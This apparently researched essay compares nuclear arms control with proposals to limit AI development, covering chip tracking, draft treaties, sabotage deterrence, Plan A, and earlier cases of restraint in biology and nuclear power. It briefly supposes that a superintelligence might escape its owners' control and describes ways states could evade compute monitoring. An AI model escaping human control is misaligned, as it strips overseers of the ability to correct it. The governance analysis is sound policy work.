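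The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and have since fallen to about 12,000. Treaties between Washington and Moscow account for part of the fall. One in 1987 eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles, and another in 1991 sharply cut long-range weapons. Both allowed inspectors onto military bases, which Stalin would never have accepted. But the largest cuts came as the Cold War ended, when both sides had less reason to want the weapons. The treaties didn't cause that political change, but they made the cuts easier to trust and harder to reverse.

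New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without any agreed limit for the first time in more than fifty years. China, which never joined these treaties, has expanded its arsenal to about 600 warheads. Control built up over decades can therefore weaken within a few years when relations between governments worsen.

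### Luck and unequal rights

The low number of nuclear-armed countries is a poor measure of how close those countries have come to war. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

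Historians disagree about how near some of these incidents came to disaster. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for the 81 years to 2026. At 2% a year, it would have had a 20% chance. The record makes a yearly risk of 5% very unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. Over another century, a yearly risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war, compared with 10% for a yearly risk of 0.1%.

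Control has also been unfair. The treaty allows five countries to keep weapons that it forbids everyone else to have, and those five have never seriously tried to disarm completely. India has long refused to join for this reason and has built its own bomb. In 2017 more than 120 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

The unfairness weakens control because it gives governments reasons to doubt the bargain. Ukraine gave up its inherited weapons in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader in 2011, whereas North Korea kept its weapons and has not been invaded.

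## Whether AI could be controlled as nuclear weapons are

Control of nuclear weapons depends mainly on counting plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is counting advanced chips, and governments could probably do that fairly well for some years. A finished AI model is much harder to control than a bomb, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

### Where AI is easier or harder to control

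| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium, in amounts that hardly change | Advanced chips, in numbers that fall every year | Easier now, harder later |
| Visible plants | A few unusual ones | Huge data centres, but also many small ones | Easy only for the largest |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | A copy costs almost nothing | Much harder |
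| Civilian value | Mostly electricity and medicine | Uses in nearly every industry | Harder |
| Ownership | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies | Somewhat harder |
| Test of possession | An explosion that sensors can detect | None | Harder |
| Danger to the owner | Accidents and retaliation | The system itself may escape control | Easier, if leaders believe it |

AI chips are in one way easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine. Few companies make the chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the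 machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain but still makes far fewer of the best chips.

Researchers measure computing capacity in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

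The biggest obstacle to controlling AI as nuclear weapons are controlled is that models can be copied. North Korea needs more plutonium for every bomb it builds, but a country that stole one dangerous model could run it on every suitable computer it had. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it the way inspectors can dismantle a warhead. Control therefore has to work before developers finish training a dangerous model.

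Private ownership of AI is a less serious obstacle to control than its civilian value. Governments can supervise private companies closely, and the American government already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But strict limits on computing would also restrict much harmless work.

The most hopeful difference from nuclear weapons is that superintelligence may endanger the country that builds it. Truman and Stalin did not fear that their own bombs would act against them. Leaders who believed this of superintelligence would have a reason not to build it, whatever their rivals did. But Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

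### How inspectors could follow the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early design for checking how companies use their chips. It has four steps:

1. Countries that make chips record each one and keep track of its owner, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The copy works like a fingerprint of the training.
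3. The company keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask for the record that explains each saved copy. They then check that repeating the recorded training would really produce that copy.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a company's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The design also tries to keep the company's data and models secret from the inspectors.

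Shavit offered the design as a set of engineering problems for others to solve. One problem was that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. More recently, researchers have therefore looked for checks that engineers can add to existing data centres. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system of such checks for rival countries, but Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks experts to point out mistakes.

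Some checks are simple. With the methods of 2025, training a large model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore replace a data centre's fast cables with slow ones, so that it could serve customers but not train large models. They could also measure its power use and rerun a few of the jobs its operator had declared.

A chip's location is fairly easy to check too. A chip that answers a signal within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away, since nothing travels faster than light. According to an analysis from Fudan University, bills introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025 would require controlled chips to have some form of location check.

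Secure monitoring inside the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years, and hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two. Until then, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres or make sure the chips stayed switched off. The chip factories need checking as well, because someone could tamper with a chip while making it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against this.

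IFP wants the American government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and to offer prizes for better methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* adds that an independent team should try to defeat the equipment and publish its results, including the failures. Such testing seems the most useful next step, since it would reveal weaknesses before a treaty depended on the equipment.

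These methods are much better at checking training than at checking what a finished model does. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was enough to watch for new training, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much. That assumption is out of date, since AI now does part of the research at the leading laboratories. Inspectors would also have to find out what the models were working on, which is harder and far more intrusive. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects the political problems to be especially severe for checks on AI inside mobile devices such as weapons.

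### A draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafted a ban on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A much more detailed 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
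| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Forbidden |

Many developers have already exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

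Countries would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and move it to a registered, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

The draft also bans research into better chips and better ways of training general AI systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and offer asylum to anyone who reported cheating.

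An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system. Inspectors could visit suspected sites up to twenty times a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agreed. This looks like a serious flaw, because either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but suspicion did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

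Leaving the proposed agreement would be harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give twelve months' notice, then hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. If it still tried to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage or bomb the project. Scher and colleagues accept that governments will not sign the agreement now and suggest approaching it in stages.

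### How better methods wear the limit down

Sixteen H100s are just few enough to stay unregistered. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. To reach the forbidden amount they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. That is slow enough to discourage most cheats. But the same chips would need only 73 days to reach the lower limit for training an existing model further, so the treaty protects that limit much less well.

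Better methods also shorten the two years. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. The table shows what happens if this continues.

| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Time on sixteen H100s | H100s that would take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
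| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |

After three years, governments would have to register single chips to keep the original margin, and then ordinary home computers. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem. They would if the plutonium needed for a bomb fell from 8 kg to 300 g in three years.

The limit is deliberately cautious, so there is some room for error. If models become dangerous only at 500 times the limit, sixteen H100s would need a thousand years to train a dangerous one with today's methods. But after less than six years of progress at the same rate, they could do it in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress.

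Regulators could lower the limits on compute as methods improved. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest doing so whenever a model matches an earlier one's test scores with less compute. This is sensible, but regulators can only test models they know about, and lower limits would require them to watch more people.

This is the reason for the ban on research. If the ban slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the two years would shrink to a month in about twelve years instead of about three. But the ban is also the hardest part of the treaty to check. A new training method may be a few pages of mathematics, and a small group with ordinary computers might find it.

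### Smuggling, renting and copying

American controls on chip sales to China are the best available test of how well governments can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. This would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country, and enough for more than 40,000 groups of chips, each just below the treaty's registration limit.

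Epoch AI combined two rough methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. It added up the chips in court cases and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes public. It also estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips in China and how many chips each dealer sells. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a company that was sending servers on to China.

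The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A treaty might work better than export controls, because selling these chips is legal inside China and only the United States is trying to stop the trade. The two governments could probably find most of the chips if both wanted to, but if China wanted to hide some, the United States would not know how many to look for.

Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out these chips, so it understates how much advanced computing power Chinese companies could use. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

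Counting chips does little to stop distillation, because training on a better model's outputs takes much less compute than developing that model did. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Companies can close such accounts, but selling access to a model still gives buyers outputs they can use to copy it. Keeping the strongest models private would prevent this, but it would also give their owners an advantage that nobody else could see.

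### Threatening sabotage

Countries might also hold each other back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with secret cyberattacks and eventually bombing data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. They compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

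The comparison is weak in several ways. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, when nobody was sure how close the rival was. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would find it very hard to judge a rival's progress. They might miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

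For the threat to work, a rival must notice the project, recognise the danger in time, be able to stop it and be willing to do so. If each of these had an 80% chance, the rival would stop the project only 41% of the time. Even a successful attack might not stop the project for long, because the developers could have copied the model elsewhere.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that fear of retaliation works against controlling AI. This fear keeps the United States from firing nuclear weapons at Russia, but it might also keep China from bombing American data centres, because China would expect to lose its own.

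Sabotage has worked against weaker countries. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends the proposal, makes a stronger argument about chips than about bombing. Threats don't work well on terrorists, so powerful countries should want one another to keep track of their own best chips, just as Americans want Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. The paper also concedes that a superintelligence would probably have to overcome nuclear deterrence before its owner could dominate the world, which would be very difficult. That makes sabotage less necessary, because a country whose missiles would still deter an invasion has less reason to risk a war over a data centre.

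### A verified pause until 2040

The most ambitious current plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, combines a treaty with the threat of sabotage. It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the plan would work.

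The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips and search for the existing ones. The project's researchers expect them to find 98.5%. They then move the chips to data centres that the other country can inspect. AI continues to improve under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

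Ten years is a compromise. A longer pause gives researchers more time, but treaties often collapse, better chips and methods make cheating easier, and the cumulative risk of other dangers, such as nuclear war, grows. The project calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to build superintelligence.

The 98.5% figure looks optimistic. It may be realistic for the giant data centres built since 2025, which hold most of the chips. But the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is more than five times the low end, and a government planning to cheat would start hiding chips before it signed.

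Change would still feel fast in daily life. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and leaves only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Forethought's main objection is that compute builds up during the pause. In the scenario, it grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times as much compute, AI improves itself five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, self-improvement that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040 it could take less than a day. This overhang is much larger than the one in Gan's example of a one-year pause.

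Plan A proposes to deter cheating by ensuring that a country that cheated would lose its AI industry. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily reach them. If one country cheated, the other would destroy its data centres. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them permission to continue.

Forethought doubts that a president would give that order. The country that had been cheated would expect to lose its own data centres in retaliation. It would also have to destroy the cheating country's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, and a few days of hesitation could be too long. Forethought would prefer that countries stop adding compute and let AI improve slowly through better software. Any intelligence explosion would then be smaller if the agreement failed,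 though better software is easier to steal and might produce systems whose reasoning is harder to follow. Stopping the growth of compute first seems wiser, because governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them.

The United States and China might also never agree to the plan. Forethought notes that the American advantage in compute would fall from ten times China's to about twice, and that China would learn all the new methods because companies would have to publish them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that make the deal attractive to China make it unacceptable to the United States. A deal that kept the American lead would be unacceptable to China. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar dispute, which better inspection equipment would not have settled.

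In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one author estimates the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% with a crude ten-year cap on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. These are a supporter's personal guesses, but the gap between a good slowdown and a crude one is bigger than the gap between a crude one and none.

### Power over the controls

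Some critics of Plan A call its chip rules a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies by describing the rules as fairly ordinary regulation. This is convincing while the rules cover only machines that cost half a million dollars. It becomes less convincing as methods improve and governments have to watch smaller computers. Plan A's ban on research is already more troubling, since it would let officials decide what scientists may study and publish.

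Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built an aligned superintelligence today, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A treaty would at least give other people time to decide who should. This is a good argument if the treaty stops everyone, but if officials exempt their own secret project, the treaty gives that project a monopoly.

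Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the public could immediately see almost all new methods, experiments and training runs, which would make it harder for a company or government to cheat or to abuse its power. But anyone with hidden chips could also use the published methods.

Even honest governments could make a halt permanent by accident. The MIRI draft has no end date, and the council must agree unanimously to change it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the ban in place forever, even after researchers had solved alignment, and a country that left would have to give up its chips. In Plan A, by contrast, people give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040, once they are very sure the systems are aligned. A mistake at that point could be impossible to reverse.

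A treaty that expired after ten years unless both countries renewed it would be less likely to make the halt permanent. But anyone cheating would know exactly when the treaty could expire and could prepare for that date.

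## Other technologies that were held back

The history of technologies other than nuclear weapons is good evidence that people can sometimes hold back a valuable technology for a long time, though many doubt it. The same history is much weaker evidence that holding back a dangerous technology makes people safer, as supporters of delay assume, and some delays have probably killed people.

### How researchers collected the cases

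In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces behind it are weaker than most people think. She lists technologies she guesses are valuable but that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, such as nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate). She did not search systematically, and took some examples from a spreadsheet by Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, and some from an early language model.

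One of her examples shows how easily such a list can mislead. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But as of 2025, about two decades after the ban ended, no strep A vaccine was on the market, so scientific difficulties may have been a bigger obstacle than the ban.

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes many more technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered, and nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Other cases had nothing to do with caution. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed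 that Parliament had banned them. The causes are often hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries surely mattered too.

Maas has about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need proper study. He thinks the true number is higher, because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned. He is probably right, but a list of successes can't show how often restraint succeeds. The 160 cases would be 16% of the total if inventors had thought of 1,000 valuable technologies, but 0.16% if they had thought of 100,000.

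AI Impacts, Grace's research group, uses a stricter rule. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By 2023 the project had investigated only three cases.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague objected, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Within two years, biologists could easily join DNA from almost any two species, and they called the result recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal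 viruses.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and voted to replace it with safety rules. The rules were a bigger burden than the pause had been. Anyone who wanted to work with random pieces of mammal DNA, for example, needed a high-security laboratory, and very few existed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the new version suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By about 1982 few restrictions remained, and that year American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

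None of the feared accidents happened. LeRoy Walters, who sat on the committee that oversaw the rules, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Scientists therefore briefly held back one of the most valuable technologies of the century.

The lack of accidents doesn't prove the pause was a mistake. If the chance of a serious accident really was 2%, a sensible pause would look unnecessary 98% of the time. A better criticism, from Fredrickson, is that the rules also restricted the experiments that could have measured the danger. Walters adds that the rules included no clear procedure for changing them, so any proposal to relax them looked like an attempt to break them. Some of the rules have lasted almost fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover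 all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

Scientists mostly obeyed the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA because they depended on public grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission. The NIH penalised his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years. A company funding its own research would have had much less to fear.

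### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some virologists deliberately make viruses more harmful or more contagious to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. As Steenhuysen reported in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (2017), American officials became more worried about such work after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and introduced the review process described in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

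The pause was narrow. It stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted, and did not apply to research funded privately or by foreign governments. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH's director said the new policy was not a significant shift, since the agency had kept funding some of these experiments. The three-year pause mainly gave officials time to write a procedure.

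Whether the pause made anyone safer depends on a risk that experts still could not agree on, even roughly, after three years of deliberation. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, or once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did these experiments, calculated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years, a risk more than three million times smaller than their lowest estimate.

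In July 2026 the government went much further and ended federal funding for "dangerous" experiments of this type. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, describes seven forbidden categories and a penalty of up to five years without new federal life science grants. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain so. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules but fears that this policy could be too loose or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should pay for safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful research.

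### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and its descendants inherit the change. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way of cutting DNA. *Trust in Science* compares what followed with the events of 1974. Scientists talked informally, published a call for restraint and then held a large conference. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Researchers could still edit embryos that would not be implanted.

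In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned him, and at the end of that year a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. As of 2025, nobody else had reported doing the same. The condemnation and prison sentence seem to have deterred others, although they came too late to stop him. The harm was limited to three children, but a single violation of limits on superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

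This case is the best evidence that delay can do good. In 2020 several laboratories reported that CRISPR could make human embryos lose large parts of a chromosome, and sometimes a whole one. If clinics had started offering embryo editing in 2016, they might have harmed many children before anyone knew. Researchers found the problem because the restraint applied to pregnancies and not to laboratory work. The recombinant DNA rules, by contrast, had obstructed research on the danger. The restraint also didn't hold up CRISPR treatments for living patients, and British and American regulators approved one for sickle-cell disease in late 2023.

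Grace finds it notable that countries avoided human genetic engineering without any explicit agreement, even though the technology might make them more competitive. But the temptation has been weak so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can test their embryos instead, and a government that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait decades for them. By 2025 a few American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, so countries' restraint may face a harder test.

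### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same forms. Its proteins use left-handed building blocks, for example. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and few natural predators could digest it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, wrote in the journal *Science* to ask other scientists not to create mirror life without strong evidence that it would be safe. They thought mirror life was at least a decade away.

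Scientists discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for such work. 虎嗅网 noted that no government had passed a law against the work and that scientists disagreed about a ban. The call shows that some researchers will give up their own projects before anyone has suffered harm. It is weak evidence about whether restraint can last, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years anyway. Supporting the call also required little sacrifice, since chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell.

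### When delay costs lives

Nuclear power is probably the most expensive case of restraint. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers learned less, and costs rose. Italy banned nuclear power entirely.

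Countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal and gas, and air pollution from those fuels kills people. Estimates of the number of deaths vary enormously:

- AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the cost of restraint at 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, which would be at most about 500,000 over fifty years.
- Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths if nuclear power had kept growing and getting cheaper as it did in the 1960s.
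- Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

Lang's figure is the least reliable because he extends an early trend for more than forty years. The German estimate is better because the economists modelled how particular power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Critics object that countries might have replaced coal with something other than nuclear power. The estimates also leave out the risk that more reactors could have helped more countries build nuclear bombs. A group of UN agencies estimated that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, and even several times that number would be small compared with the deaths from coal.

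Genetically modified crops are a more disputed case. AI Impacts lists them but has not investigated them. In an online discussion of *Efficacy of AI activism*, a reader doubted that Europe has a moratorium, since it imports many modified crops and farmers there grow at least one. The best-known example is Golden Rice, which scientists announced in 2000. It contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills young children. In 2021 the Philippines allowed farmers to grow it, but a court withdrew the permit in 2024 after farmers and campaigners, including Greenpeace, challenged it.

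In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. If each child who died lost 65 years, that would be about 22,000 deaths. Supporters of the rice have often implied far more. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates wrote that lack of vitamin A causes one to two million preventable deaths a year. A study published the year before had found about 106,000 in 2013. Whichever figure is right, Golden Rice would have prevented only some of the deaths.

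People also disagree about who caused the delay. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that campaigners were not mainly to blame, because breeders still had no version that yielded as well as ordinary rice. That seems right about the early years but not about 2024, when a court stopped farmers who already had the seed from growing it. The delay probably led to deaths, though far fewer than its fiercest critics suggest.

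Delay can easily last too long because, as Korzekwa points out, people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. During the Covid-19 pandemic, drug companies could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. He thinks this might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines already had approval. AI Impacts estimates that 100,000 to a million people died as a result.

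### What made restraint possible

| Technology | Commercial value when people held back | Who could do it | Visible harm | Ease of resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small, later huge | University laboratories, mostly on public money | None | Easy |
| More dangerous viruses | Small | A few specialist laboratories | Accidents in related work | Easy |
| Heritable gene editing | Small | Many laboratories and clinics | One scandal | Technically easy, politically hard |
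| Mirror life | None yet | Nobody yet | None | Not yet relevant |
| Nuclear power | Large, but spread thinly | Governments and power companies | Famous accidents | Slow and expensive |
| Modified crops | Large | Seed companies and farmers | Little or none | Slow |
| General AI | Enormous | A few leading companies, with others close behind | Some incidents | Probably very easy |

Commercial value is the most worrying difference between AI and the four cases in biology. People also restrained nuclear power, a technology worth billions, but Korzekwa doubts that any one company could have collected much of that value, because cleaner air benefits everyone. AI companies can charge their customers directly. A reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than the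 owner of a reactor. Maas also thinks AI mostly lacks the conditions that made earlier restraint easier, such as a long and uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way. These cases show that people can delay a valuable technology, but not that they could delay AI for long.

The small number of leading AI companies makes restraint easier. Visible harm from AI might also help, because one frightening event can change opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident of 2011. But the public's reaction is hard to steer. Korzekwa notes that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, yet many people took it as a reason to abolish them.

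Grace finds it hard to believe that a halt to AI would never end, though some people fear this. Most precedents support her view. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA work within months. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article about it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Nuclear power is the main counterexample, because builders lost skills and plants became more expensive. AI development would probably restart much faster, since the chips and programs would still exist, and the overhang from a pause could even speed it up.

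### Why the record is thin

The harms of delay are easier to estimate than its benefits. Economists can compare deaths from coal smoke with those in a model of a world with more nuclear reactors, although the result depends heavily on the model. Nobody can count the pandemics that a funding pause prevented. A tally of known results therefore tends to make delay look worse than it was. But a list of technologies that people successfully held back makes restraint look easier than it is.

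The four cases in biology are also less independent than they appear, and are closer to one example than to four. The people who called for restraint on gene editing and mirror life knew the Asilomar story and partly copied it, and all four cases involve scientists who rely heavily on public grants and on one another's good opinion. The AI industry is very different, with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in going faster.

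## Attempts to slow AI since 2023

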